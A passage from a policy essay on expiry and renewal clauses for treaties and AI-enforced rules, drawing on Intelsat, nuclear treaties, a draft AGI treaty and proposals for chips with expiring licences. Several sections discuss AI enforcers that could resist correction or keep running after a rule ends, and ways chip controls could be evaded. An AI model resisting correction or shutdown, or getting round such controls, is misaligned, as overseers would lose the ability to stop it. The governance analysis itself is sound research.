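| US share of votes | 61% at first, never below about 50.6% | At most 40% on the board |
| Important decisions | 12.5 votes more than the US held, or in some cases 8.5 after 60 days | Two thirds of the votes, from at least four governors, or all governors but three |
| US power to block them | Alone | With three other governors |
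| Management | COMSAT | COMSAT for six more years, then Intelsat's own staff |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed after consultation |
| End date | When the definitive agreement took effect | None |

The handover of management had a much firmer deadline than the interim agreement. COMSAT's new contract ended six years after the definitive agreement took effect. Before then, the board had to study permanent arrangements, report on them by the fourth year and have a Director General in office. COMSAT would have lost its contract even if these preparations had gone badly, so it could not keep its position by delaying them.

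The definitive agreement also allowed members to amend the treaty against the wishes of its largest investor. Each member state had one vote, and two thirds of those present had to approve an amendment. It then took effect if two thirds of all members ratified it, provided they held two thirds of the investment. If 85% of members ratified it, their share of the investment didn't matter.

The rules on regional systems were less clear. Members were to give their opinion on any proposed system by a two-thirds vote. A letter published by the U.S. State Department shows that negotiators disagreed about what would happen if a favourable opinion got less than two thirds of the vote. The American delegation thought this would count as a refusal. Members eventually agreed that the opinions would only be recommendations, so even a refusal could not stop a country from going ahead.

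It is not obvious why the United States gave up so much, since the interim agreement would have continued indefinitely. Washburn thought COMSAT's managers saw the change as inevitable because membership was growing so fast, from 69 countries to 79 during the talks. Hadshar's account suggests two further reasons. The system had reached worldwide coverage in 1969, so the United States had already made the early choices it wanted to control. It also needed other countries to build ground stations or allow them on their territory, and it wanted their goodwill in the Cold War. The promise of new talks probably mattered because other countries had something to bargain with when the talks began.

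Governments wrote the definitive agreement to last, and in 1985 Washburn said with satisfaction that nobody had asked to amend it. Ten years later Intelsat's own lawyer, Wear (1995), wrote in *INTELSAT* that parts of the founding documents had become "tightly restrictive" as cables and private satellites took its customers, and that members were finding it harder to agree on changes. With no date set for new talks, the next large change came when one powerful member forced it. In 2000 the US Congress passed a law requiring Intelsat's privatization, as Katkin (2005) recounts in *Communication Breakdown?*. The process began in 2001, and in 2005 private investors bought the satellites for $5 billion.

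### Two nuclear treaties and their end dates

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looked at how eight earlier agreements on weapons and the environment could end. The agreements mostly set out how a dissatisfied state could leave, and a few also had an end date. None listed conditions under which the treaty would lapse because it had achieved its purpose.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, allows only five countries to have nuclear weapons and obliges them to negotiate in good faith towards giving the weapons up. It required a conference 25 years later, in 1995, to decide by a majority of members whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The conference could not choose to let the treaty lapse. Some countries without nuclear weapons wanted a series of fixed periods, so that they could make each renewal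 depend on progress towards disarmament.

They did not get this. In May 1995 the conference made the treaty permanent without a vote, because a majority clearly supported doing so. In return, the nuclear powers accepted a stronger system of regular reviews, a list of aims that included a ban on nuclear tests, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Governments finished negotiating the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never taken effect, and the Middle East resolution remains unfulfilled. The reviews continue every few years, but they lack the force of the 1995 conference because the treaty no longer needs to be renewed.

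For the nuclear powers, this was an excellent deal. It may also have been good for everyone else, because a lapse could have set off a race for nuclear weapons, and Finke counts only one withdrawal since, by North Korea. But members could use their leverage only once. Any deadline has the same weakness if the people who decide on renewal can also abolish the deadline, as Congress did with many of the 2017 tax cuts.

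New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It took effect in February 2011 and would expire after ten years unless the two governments extended it, which they could do for no more than five years. They used the full extension in 2021, so only a new agreement could keep the limits legally binding after February 2026. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year if the United States did the same, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in force.

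New START's predecessor, START, had also expired in December 2009 before a replacement was ready. But the United States and Russia were close to a new agreement then, and New START took effect 14 months later. The end date put pressure on them both times, but it led to a new treaty only when they were already willing to make one.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, shows a third possibility. It would have continued past 1936 by default, but any member could end it for all of them with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later. Such a rule lets the least satisfied member decide whether the limits continue for everyone.

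### A draft treaty for building AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a draft treaty by MacAskill for an "Intelsat for AGI". He presents it as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would pay companies to build AGI for them and would stop large training runs that the project had not approved.

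MacAskill's aims include preventing any single country from controlling superintelligence and having the project avoid locking in major decisions where it can. He therefore makes the treaty interim, which fits his general preference for temporary commitments. Members would make definitive arrangements within five years after AGI arrived or by 2045, whichever came first.

Votes would be proportional to ownership. The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would own 15% between them. The treaty would reserve 10% for countries that respect its limits on training, and the remaining 23% would be sold in stages to other countries and to companies. Ordinary decisions would need a majority of votes, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including amendments to the treaty, would need two thirds.

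The two-thirds rule gives the United States a veto, because all the other owners together have only 48%. If every share carries a vote, the United States needs another 14⅔ points to pass an amendment. The eight other founders could provide 15, but only if nearly all of them agreed. Otherwise it would need votes from later members.

The treaty gives no votes to companies, however, and this could strengthen the United States a good deal. If companies bought *c* percentage points of the project, and only shares with votes counted towards the total, the American share of the vote would be

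52 / (100 − *c*).

This reaches two thirds when *c* is 22, so the United States could amend the treaty alone if companies bought nearly all the shares on sale. It might also be able to do so on the first day, before anyone had bought any of the 23%. If those unsold shares carried no votes, the United States would have 52 out of 77, or 67.5%.

In a summary in the same article, major decisions also need the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The draft treaty leaves out this safeguard, which would stop the United States from amending the treaty alone but would not remove its veto.

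MacAskill defends the American majority as necessary to get the United States to join, and the history of Intelsat supports him. The United States had an even larger share of the votes under the interim agreement of 1964. Unlike that agreement, however, the AGI draft does not specify what would happen if the talks failed. Nor does it specify how many votes the definitive arrangements would need or who would call the talks.

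If the interim treaty continued, as Intelsat's did, the United States would keep its 52% for as long as it refused to agree to anything else. If the treaty ended, the ban on outside training would presumably end too, and the members would have to divide a project that owned the most powerful AI in the world, with half its computers in the United States. Either outcome could suit the United States better than a fair compromise.

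The start of the five years is also uncertain. The draft defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. If members disagree about whether AGI has been achieved, an expert committee decides, but the draft doesn't specify who appoints the experts. A member that gained from delay would want to choose them, and even an honest committee could argue for years about what counts as "essentially every" task.

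### When to lift a limit on AI training

Finke considers a different agreement, which would limit how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed it, that some weaker countries have not, and that no member can switch off another's computers. The limit would slow AI progress but not stop it, because developers could still improve their methods and data. A permanent limit would also forgo much of the benefit of AI, so the members have to decide when to raise it.

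He judges each possible condition for doing so by four criteria, listed here in the order of importance he suggests:

1. Accuracy, or whether the condition is met only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it.
2. Preservation of sovereignty, meaning that states keep a plausible way out if they change their minds.
3. Verifiability, so that everyone can tell whether the condition has been met.
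4. Precedent in earlier treaties that worked.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events that let a state withdraw | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
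| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that members write later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

A fixed date does well on every criterion except the one Finke considers most important, because it arrives whether or not AI has become safer. Nobody can dispute whether five years have passed, states are used to such clauses, and a date can serve until somebody works out a better condition. But Finke adds that developers who expect the limit to lapse will spend its last years preparing to train much larger systems. Everyone who wants to influence the decision will also know when to apply pressure.

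Progress in safety is the most accurate condition, but people would have to agree on how to measure it. Finke discusses several tests. One would require a capable AI system that paid attackers cannot trick into producing harmful output. Another would require researchers to explain a system's output fully from what happens inside it. He recommends none of them yet, because passing any one of them would not show that AI was safe in every way that matters.

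Finke therefore recommends that the agreement last five years, while a new organisation drafts the conditions for raising the limit. These must cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If members can't agree on the conditions within the five years, they may extend the agreement for two years or terminate it. Finke requires the members' consent because some will find the organisation's conditions too strict and others too lax. If unanimity looks hopeless, he suggests naming a smaller group of states whose agreement would be enough.

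Members could also withdraw individually in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on a case in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the members and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free of the limit at about the time its rival could start training. About seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods. If every capable country signed, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

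The plan's weak point is that the limit presumably lapses after five years if members agree on neither the conditions nor an extension. A government that wanted to train larger systems would then have a strong reason to reject whatever the organisation proposed, even though a failure to agree would not be evidence that the danger had passed. By Finke's own ranking, the limit should stay in place until members adopt conditions for raising it, as the Intelsat interim agreement did until its replacement was ready. But that would let a member that was cautious, or behind in AI, keep the limit for ever, and fewer states might sign. The two-year extension is a compromise, but it still requires agreement from the members who would gain from a lapse.

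### When the leading country keeps getting stronger

The Europeans who signed in 1964 could wait because they expected the American lead to shrink. Hadshar warns that AGI might widen it instead. If the United States became more dominant, it would be less willing to trade future influence for control now, and a promise to renegotiate would be worth less to its partners.

A simple model of bargaining shows how much this could matter. Suppose a lasting agreement is worth 100 in total. If talks fail, the United States gets *u* and its partners get *p*. If the two sides split the gain from agreeing equally, the partners receive

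(100 + *p* − *u*) / 2.

With *u* at 50 and *p* at 20, they receive 35. If AGI then raises *u* to 70 and lowers *p* to 5, they receive only 17.5, even though nobody has broken or amended the treaty. In the satellite talks, by contrast, *p* was rising as Europe developed its own technology.

The partners now have considerable leverage. The Dutch company ASML makes machines needed to produce the best chips, and Forethought suggests that countries in the supply chain could threaten to withhold such equipment or sell it to China. This threat would weaken once the United States had enough chips or an industry of its own. A deadline five years after AGI would probably come too late for the partners to use the threat.

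They could instead insist on settling the definitive terms, or at least the default, before they join. The proposal contains two mechanisms that could help, though the draft treaty doesn't mention them. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. The AI's weights would also be encrypted and divided among the founders, if that proves technically possible, and unlocking them would require two thirds of the founders.

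If the treaty required the project to stop when talks fail, these devices would lower *u*. With *u* at 20 and *p* at 10, the partners would receive 45. But the threat to stop has to be credible when the talks take place. By then the members might depend on the project's AI for their economies and defence, and the partners might be as unwilling to switch it off as the Americans. A rival outside the treaty would give them another reason not to stop. The United States might also have copied the weights or trained another system in secret, in which case the devices would not lower *u* much.

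Adopting Intelsat's rule, which let 85% of members amend the treaty even if the largest investor objected, would remove the formal American veto but would not make the United States comply. When Intelsat's members wrote the rule, they could realistically hope to run their own satellites if the largest investor left.

Under Finke's proposed agreement, power could shift toward either country. He assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China. A limit on computing power could narrow that lead or make it depend on who finds better training methods. A country that expected to pull ahead would want the limit to lapse after five years, while one that was falling behind would want to extend it. Neither can know in advance which position it will be in, so the best time to agree on whether the limit lapses by default is at the start.

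## Giving an AI-enforced rule an expiry date

When a treaty such as New START expires, the officials who carried it out stop because their governments tell them to. If AI systems rather than officials enforce a rule, they may keep enforcing it after it expires as law. An expiry date for such a rule therefore has to make the AI systems stop enforcing it as well as end its legal force.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes reauthorization clauses with this kind of enforcement in mind. He finds temporary commitments most attractive where nobody is yet wise enough to choose well, such as on the rights of AI systems, the use of resources in space, and the governance of a project to build AGI.

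MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital. He also expects companies to train AI systems not to ask for rights, so that the companies can keep owning them. If a government wrote that ownership into an AGI-enforced law, an early mistake could affect nearly everyone who ever lived. A reauthorization clause would require another vote to keep the law in force, though it would not itself correct the mistake.

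*Stable Agreements*, an older report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, similarly suggests that parties to an agreement made before advanced AI should bind themselves to accept some decisions made after it is developed, when people will know more. The parties can set the standards for those decisions at the start.

### Years or computation

MacAskill mentions that a law could expire either after a fixed number of years, such as twenty, or after a fixed amount of "subjective" time, measured by how much computation computers have done. If AI comes to do most research and administration, the pace of change will depend heavily on how much work the AI does. The conditions a twenty-year rule was written for might then be gone after one year.

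Suppose drafters set a budget equal to twenty years of computation at the rate on the day the law passes. If that rate grows continuously by a fraction *g* a year, the law expires after

*T* = ln(1 + 20*g*) / *g*

years. If computation doubles every year, *g* is 0.69 and the law lasts 3.9 years. If it doubles every six months, the law lasts 2.4 years, or 29 months. The talks on Intelsat's definitive agreement alone took 27 months, so a computation clock could easily run out before people had finished discussing what should come next.

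The rule could also become permanent if a war or a shortage of chips made yearly computation halve every ten years, because the total would then never reach the budget. A law that restricts AI training would delay its own expiry by reducing computation, so the more effective it was, the longer it would last.

People could manipulate an expiry date measured in computation, unlike one set by the calendar. Opponents of the rule could run pointless calculations to make it expire sooner, while its supporters could delay expiry by moving their work to machines that nobody counts. Better algorithms also get more done with the same computation, so the rule would stay in force through more change before a fixed computation budget ran out.

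Computation is difficult to count even when everyone reports honestly. Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details* points out that controls based on computation require a detailed method for adding up the computation used to train and run a model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives an example of double counting. One chip does 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip keeps only a running total, the first adds the 3,000 operations behind the returned result to its own 2,000 and records 5,000. The paper suggests that each chip keep a separate figure for every chip that contributed, which would take about 30 megabytes for a million chips. This method measures the computation behind one result, but a law that expired when computation reached a national or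 worldwide total would need reports from nearly every large computer.

An expiry condition, whether a date or a level of AI capability, can weaken a rule meant to reassure a rival. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. It could hand valuable assets to a third party and get them back on a set date or when AI reached a certain level. But a government with bad intentions could keep its promise until the assets were returned, then attack. Among other options, they suggest returning the assets long after AI reaches that level, which would give rivals time to negotiate or catch up.

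A reauthorization clause could also combine a calendar limit with a computation limit. A rule might end after twenty years or a set amount of computation, whichever came first, but never with less than two years' notice. The calendar limit would guarantee that the rule ended, and the notice would give people time to decide whether to renew it.

### Four things that have to happen

The AI enforcing the rule first needs to know that the expiry date has arrived. A language model has no clock, so it relies on what its operators put in its prompt or let it look up. In a thread on the OpenAI community forum, active in February 2026, a user complained that OpenAI was inserting a date into prompts and that this broke evaluations. In the permanent institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe, whoever briefs the fresh copies of the AI could leave out that the twenty years are over. Even an honest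 AI could be misled this way, so the date has to come from a source that the rule's supporters don't control.

Somebody then has to decide whether a renewal is valid. The result of Hawaii's 1996 vote on holding a constitutional convention depended on whether blank ballots counted, and a court had to settle it. An AI enforcing a constitution could face a similar question about its own mandate. *Treaty-Following AI*, by Maas and Olasunkanmi, proposes AI agents that obey their government except where an order would breach a designated treaty. The agents could interpret the treaty themselves under the ordinary rules of international law, or the treaty could set up an arbitral body. If the agents interpret it, they decide whether their own authority continues. Arbitrators would make that decision instead, but the agents would still have to accept the ruling.

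Digital signatures, like those in a Bitcoin wallet, require less judgment, but a program that counts them cannot detect whether someone threatened the keyholders.

The third step is for enforcement to stop or change. If training is the only safeguard, this step depends entirely on the AI's cooperation. If the expiry clause is part of the constitution, an AGI that enforces the text faithfully should stop. But training might also have taught it to keep the institution going. Civic AI, a project on small community AI systems, warns that timers limit only what a running system does. If the system was rewarded for persistence or resistance to correction, the problem began much earlier, in training.

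People can also force a system to stop by cutting off its power, chips or access to data. They don't need the AI's consent, but they may not dare to do this if the same system also runs hospitals. It would be safer to enforce a temporary rule with a system that does nothing else. Drafters have to settle what happens to orders the system has already given, or enforcement could continue after the rule expires, as surveillance did under Section 702.

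Finally, every copy and successor of the AI has to stop enforcing the rule too. Such a system is hard to destroy because its copies are scattered, which also makes it hard to notify them all. A copy restored from a backup may have no record of the deadline, and a newer model may have learned the rule without its expiry clause. Unless something outside the AI controls which copies can run, every copy has to cooperate.

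*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute (2025)* argues that the only reliable way to switch off a distant chip is to make it need a fresh licence at intervals and then not issue one. The chip's owner controls what information reaches it and can therefore block any order to stop, but cannot forge a signed licence. Civic AI's slogan for the same principle is "no attestation, no runtime".

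### Chips whose rules run out

That paper and the one by Petrie and Aarne belong to a three-part series commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funder. The series describes an AI chip with two additions. A guarantee processor monitors what the chip does and can block it. A secure enclosure around the hardware shows whether anyone has tampered with it and, in the stronger versions, permanently disables the chip if anyone tries. For example, the processor might block the chip from helping to train a very large model unless the model had passed certain safety tests. It would enforce this rule regardless of the goals the AI running on the chip was trained to pursue.

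*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part, explains how the rules would expire. Every guarantee processor would hold the public keys of a group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, and would accept new rules only if all the approvers had signed them. Each set of rules would last for a limited time, such as three months, which a clock on the chip would measure. The first versions might last only a month, so that engineers could fix mistakes quickly. If the owner had not installed an update by the deadline, the chip would lock down or fall back to a baseline ruleset, a short and fairly restrictive list of things it may always do.

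This reverses the usual effect of a sunset clause, which is to free people from regulation, as when a licensing board in Texas expires. When the deadline on one of these chips passes, its owner loses permission to use it. Aarne and Petrie want the deadline because owners could otherwise keep an old version of the rules that they preferred, so its main purpose is to make owners obey the latest rules.

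Petrie and Aarne consider timing the licences with either a real-time clock or a counter of the chip's cycles. The counter is a small version of MacAskill's computation clock, and an owner can delay a licence's expiry by leaving the chip idle. If a chip has three months' worth of cycles left and sits idle for a year, it can still run for three months under rules that everyone else has replaced. An owner could therefore stockpile idle chips to avoid newer rules. Petrie and Aarne suggest that usage reports might reduce this risk.

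With three-month licences, a chip's owner can ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences shorten that period but make more work for operators, some of whom keep their chips off the internet for security. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences to such chips through a data diode, a device that lets data in but not out.

Some of the parts already exist. Many devices accept new firmware (the low-level code that runs a device) only if the manufacturer has signed it, and some refuse to go back to an older version. Attackers have defeated some of these checks by disturbing the voltage at the right instant. The complete chip is still a proposal. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027 and outlined a programme costing $10 million to $100 million to develop a working version. They estimated that designing the guarantee processor would take 10 to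 40 person-years. They also roughly estimated that, if manufacturers built the additions into the chips themselves, the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. In February 2026 Patell and Guest still thought the technology might need several years.

Even a finished version would not reach every copy of an enforcing AI. The chips could record where they had sent a model's weights and prove that no copy had gone elsewhere, but they could do nothing about a copy that somebody had already moved to ordinary hardware.

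### A veto for every approver

Because every approver must sign an update, any of them can block a change. Aarne and Petrie see this mainly as a protection against abuse, since no state could use the rules for its own political ends. But new restrictions also have to wait for the approver least worried about risk. Adding approvers lengthens this delay, though it also makes abuse harder.

Expiry makes the veto far more powerful, because an approver that refuses to sign anything could shut down every chip in the system when the current rules run out. Aarne and Petrie are particularly concerned about a state that has secretly learned to bypass the rules on its own chips. It could disable everyone else's chips by withholding its signature, while continuing to use its own.

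Their remedy is to let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current rules without changing them. Suppose there are five approvers and an extension needs three signatures. If four want to relax a rule and the fifth refuses, the four must choose between extending the old rule and letting their own chips lock down. They will presumably extend it, and can keep doing so every three months forever, so the expiry date doesn't cure the deadlock.

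The four are in a stronger position if they want a stricter rule instead, because they can refuse to extend the old one, and the approver that wanted more freedom would dislike the fallback most. The fallback would also hurt their own chips, so the threat may not be believable. Still, a strict fallback generally helps whoever wants stricter rules, whereas a lapse under Finke's treaty would help whoever wanted none.

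Extensions also create a new way to cheat, because after everyone has agreed to a stricter update, a few approvers could secretly extend the old rules and keep using them in some of their data centres. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder but brings back the risk of blackmail. With only three approvers, a majority is two, and those two could make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie also suggest having chips prove which version they are running, or having approvers keep their keys in devices that cannot sign two conflicting versions, though they leave the details of the second idea to further research.

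Aarne and Petrie discuss letting a supermajority change the rules instead of requiring unanimity. But each major state would fear that the others might combine against it, for instance by slowing the type of chip it uses most, and would probably bargain for a veto anyway. They also consider accepting the veto as a good thing, because AI development could affect everyone and so perhaps should continue only while all the major powers agree. The veto would be easier to tolerate if it covered only chips for AI research, while chips that run finished systems kept working under the baseline.

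An update could also change the approval process. The approvers could agree to lower the number of signatures required over time, as some Bitcoin wallets do, so that a single holdout would eventually lose its veto. They could equally agree to abolish the expiry date, as the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did in 1995.

### What should apply if nobody renews the rule

| Default | Who can afford to block a renewal | Main danger |
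|---|---|---|
| No rule | Those whom the rule restrains | An unrelated quarrel ends a limit that nearly everyone needs |
| The old rule | Those whom the old rule favours | AI systems go on enforcing a rule that most people want to change |
| A minimal baseline | Those who can manage with what the baseline allows | Nobody can correct a mistake in the baseline |

The first two defaults have the same faults here as in a treaty or a statute, but AI enforcement makes the second worse. People often ignore an outdated law, as Portuguese governments ignored the economic clauses of their constitution, but they could not ignore one enforced by AI systems that were unable to refuse.

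A baseline is a compromise, and its effect depends on what it permits. Aarne and Petrie would allow any computation on a cluster of chips that is too small to do much harm and has little bandwidth to the outside. They would also allow approved tasks, such as running a model that authorities had judged safe, on any number of chips. They compare the baseline to a bill of rights because no later update could take these permissions away.

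For the same reason, the baseline is itself a permanent rule. Petrie and Aarne warn that if the baseline had a security flaw, nobody could repair it without the users' cooperation. Approval of a model would also be irrevocable, although people may discover only years later how dangerous the model is. The right level for the baseline is hard to choose too, because a generous one leaves little for the approvers to govern and a very strict one is almost the same as shutting the chips down. They think early versions of the technology probably could not include a baseline.

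For a constitution, the baseline could be a caretaker government with limited powers and a duty to hold elections by a fixed date. This would avoid the interregnum Madison feared without leaving the old constitution in force. It would also give the people in power a reason to renegotiate, as long as they would not be the caretakers.

A baseline generally seems the best of the three where a lapse could cause a disaster, provided that engineers or drafters can get the baseline right the first time. It is safer to let a rule lapse completely if it mainly protects those in power.

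### Documents and small systems that expire

Less ambitious proposals would put expiry dates on the instructions that AI systems follow. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, proposes "epoch limits" for documents such as system prompts, which tell an AI agent how to behave in a particular job. Each document would list the events that make it invalid, set a date by which someone must review it even if none of them occurs, and name the person responsible for starting the review. For example, an agent's instructions might need a review once the collection of documents it searches had changed by more than a set amount.

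The model comes from aviation. Under DO-330, a standard for software tools used in certifying aircraft systems, a change in a tool's working environment can end its approval unless the company using the tool shows that the change makes no difference. Zietsman argues that AI documents, by contrast, stay valid indefinitely unless somebody objects. He reports that published standards and guidance in nine regulated sectors don't require expiry limits in AI governance documents. He proposes an "epoch limit" as part of his own framework, PromptQ. The limit is only a declaration, so an agent could continue to follow an expired prompt unless something outside the agent checked the date.

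Civic AI goes further and would retire the system itself. It is a project by Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Emmer de Albuquerque Green of the University of Oxford. They call their small community systems Kami, after the Japanese spirits that belong to one place. Each would have a stated purpose, a cap on its computing power and an expiry date, and outside infrastructure would check the caps. The expiry date is partly meant to prevent "zombie agents", which keep running because nobody turns them off.

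Civic AI gives the example of a community that sets up an AI system to help after a flood, licensed for six weeks. The system deletes personal data after 90 days unless people choose to transfer it. Before the shutdown, it passes its maps and institutional records to the housing office, and somebody tests whether the service can continue without it. Civic AI also recommends practising the handover twice a year. This deals with the problem of a system too useful to switch off, because the public service continues when the software ends.

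Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, imagines a county historical society with a Kami, an AI system that answers questions about local records. The Kami has a three-year charter. Unless the society's board votes to renew it, the Kami is retired, but the archive remains. Stanger writes that none of this is hypothetical, but the examples from Taiwan that follow show citizens deliberating online, not AI systems that expired on schedule.

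Small versions exist. Tang told archive.tw that a Kami runs on an ordinary laptop and that its owner can retire it by contract, and described to MIT Solve giving one ideas to work on overnight. But switching off a program on one's own laptop is easy, and is little evidence that people could retire a system that controlled the police.

The most widely influential documents set out how leading developers' models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec its formal framework for model behaviour. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe it as a living document that changes as OpenAI collects feedback and finds new cases. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* likewise describes Claude's constitution as a living document and a continuous work in progress.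 Both documents are therefore expected to change, but these descriptions give no date for revision. The developer can improve such a document at any time, which suits an early draft, but the developer also decides when to review it.

Adding an expiry date to one of these documents would not be enough to change the models, because a trained model keeps its behaviour until the company retrains or withdraws it. Even before the text expires, a model's behaviour matches it only loosely. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution's ideals. A reauthorization clause for an AI constitution would therefore need to cover the models as well, for example by requiring the company to withdraw any model trained on an expired version.

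## Who would control the renewal of an AI-enforced rule

Even if every copy of an enforcing AI would stop on the expiry date, someone has to decide beforehand whether to renew the rule. If the rule has strengthened its supporters, they may control that decision.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill calls this danger "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, a government uses ten secure years to gain twenty more, and those twenty to gain forty. At each stage its leaders only have to prepare the next one, so they don't need a plan for ruling forever.

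The leaders are much more likely to last if each stage is longer than the one before. Suppose they have a 95% chance of surviving each stage. Five stages of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 years add up to 310 years, and the leaders have a 77% chance of surviving all five. If they could never secure more than ten years at a time, they would have to survive 31 stages, and their chance would be only 20%.

A group might also deepen its control over time, at first only keeping itself in office and later locking in particular laws. MacAskill therefore thinks the point of no return could come well before anyone has an AI that can enforce a constitution indefinitely. He thinks somebody could probably reach that point today.

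Under a twenty-year reauthorization clause, the leaders in his example would face a vote in year 20, when they are already secure until year 30. The vote can threaten them only if they could still lose it. They may not even need to cancel the vote. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that voters restrain a government by threatening to remove it, but a government can also restrain voters, for instance by limiting free speech. It adds that AI may help those in power more than everyone else. Qureshi summarises an interview in which Hadshar, who wrote the history of Intelsat, argues that a small group could gain extreme power without a coup, and that elections would continue but might no longer matter.

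Jefferson relied on deaths to give a country a new majority within nineteen years. MacAskill expects advanced AI to make very long lives possible, and digital minds need not age at all, so the people who passed a law might still be voting on it centuries later. New voters might not change the result either, if their makers can choose their preferences. MacAskill thinks the subjects of a future dictator would probably support the regime because somebody had designed them to, so the regime could win an honest vote on renewal.

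### Interim constitutions that buy time

*Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) describes a hopeful version of the same process. "Viatopia" is MacAskill's word for a society on course for something close to the best possible outcome. In this version, the country that leads in AI pauses its most advanced development for one month. Its leaders may then decide that they need another month, and later several more. A one-month pause is much easier to agree on than one lasting decades, and the leading country could plausibly manage it alone without losing its lead.

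The leading country could also invite every other country to a one-month convention to write a constitution for the world after AGI. If the delegates could not settle a question such as who owns the resources of space, they could adopt a constitution for one year and renegotiate it before it expired. Each time, they would know more and have better AI advice. MacAskill thinks the whole process might take months, or thousands of years if people insisted on thinking everything through without relying on AI.

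Jacob Watts, commenting on MacAskill's post, doubted that the two processes are so alike. He argued that a government that entrenches itself keeps the same goal and its power helps it gain more, whereas people who are deliberating may change their minds, so it is less clear why one extension should lead to a longer one. Watts also objected that ever longer interim terms amount to gradual lock-in, first for a month, then for a year, and so on.

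The second objection is strong, but it applies more to the length of the terms than to the number of renewals. If terms last 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 years, people vote on the constitution five times in 31 years, compared with 31 times if every term lasts one year. Delegates could therefore allow many renewals but forbid any term to be longer than the first. Such frequent votes would be tiring and would give anyone who wanted to block a renewal a chance to do so every year.

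Another reader, OscarD, said that people who want fast AI progress may oppose even a one-month pause if its supporters openly describe it as a possible first step towards a very long one.

Countries have often used interim constitutions, with mixed results. Zulueta-Fülscher (2015), in *Interim Constitutions*, counted 30 since 1990, 20 of them in countries affected by armed conflict. Most set up a process for writing a final constitution, which took between a few months and ten years, but nine were still in force in 2015. Interim provisions tended to survive into the final text, since keeping a clause is easier than agreeing on a new one. Zulueta-Fülscher advises drafters to set an expiry date, decide what happens if negotiators miss a deadline, and avoid a very high amendment threshold. If the parties refuse to compromise, one option is to lower the number of votes needed to approve the final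 text.

South Africa replaced its interim constitution with a permanent one. The Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Certification of the Constitution of the Republic of South Africa 1996* (1996) explains that a Constitutional Assembly with a popular mandate had two years to adopt a new text by a two-thirds majority. The text had to comply with principles the negotiating parties had already agreed on, and it had no legal force until the court certified that it complied. The Assembly met its deadline, but in September 1996 the court refused to certify the text. Among other faults, the text did not entrench fundamental rights or adequately protect the independence of watchdogs such as the Auditor-General. The Assembly passed an amended version on 11 October, which the court then certified, according to ConstitutionNet's *Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution*. The Assembly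 therefore needed approval from a court that could judge the text only against principles others had written.

Mali's interim government has turned out as Watts feared. After a coup in August 2020, the country began a transition that was supposed to last eighteen months, according to Journal du Mali's *Six ans après, ce que la transition a changé* (2026). The military government later promised civilian rule by March 2024. In July 2025 its leader, General Assimi Goïta, signed a charter giving himself five more years. A council appointed by the military had approved the charter unanimously, two months after the government dissolved all political parties, according to International IDEA's *Mali's new charter allows unlimited terms for junta leader* (2025). AFP's *Mali junta chief approves law giving him unlimited mandate* (2025) reports that Goïta can renew the mandate "as many times as necessary"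 without an election. By August 2026 Mali still had no timetable for returning to elected institutions.

### When the beneficiaries gain votes

The legal scholar Ozan Varol defines a temporary constitution as one that expires on a set date unless people re-enact it through the regular amendment procedure (Albert (2013) interviewed him about the idea in *New Scholarship Review*). Renewal then takes as many votes as an amendment, usually more than half.

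Suppose renewing a rule requires 60% of the votes. The people who benefit from it hold 45% when it begins, and the rule helps them gain another 5 percentage points every decade. They always vote to renew it, and everyone else votes against renewal.

| Year | Beneficiaries | Opponents | Renewal, if it takes 60% | Falling repeal threshold | Repeal under that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 55% | No vote yet | 60% | Fails |
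| 10 | 50% | 50% | Would fail | 55% | Fails |
| 20 | 55% | 45% | Would fail | 50% | Fails |
| 30 | 60% | 40% | Would pass | 50% | Fails |

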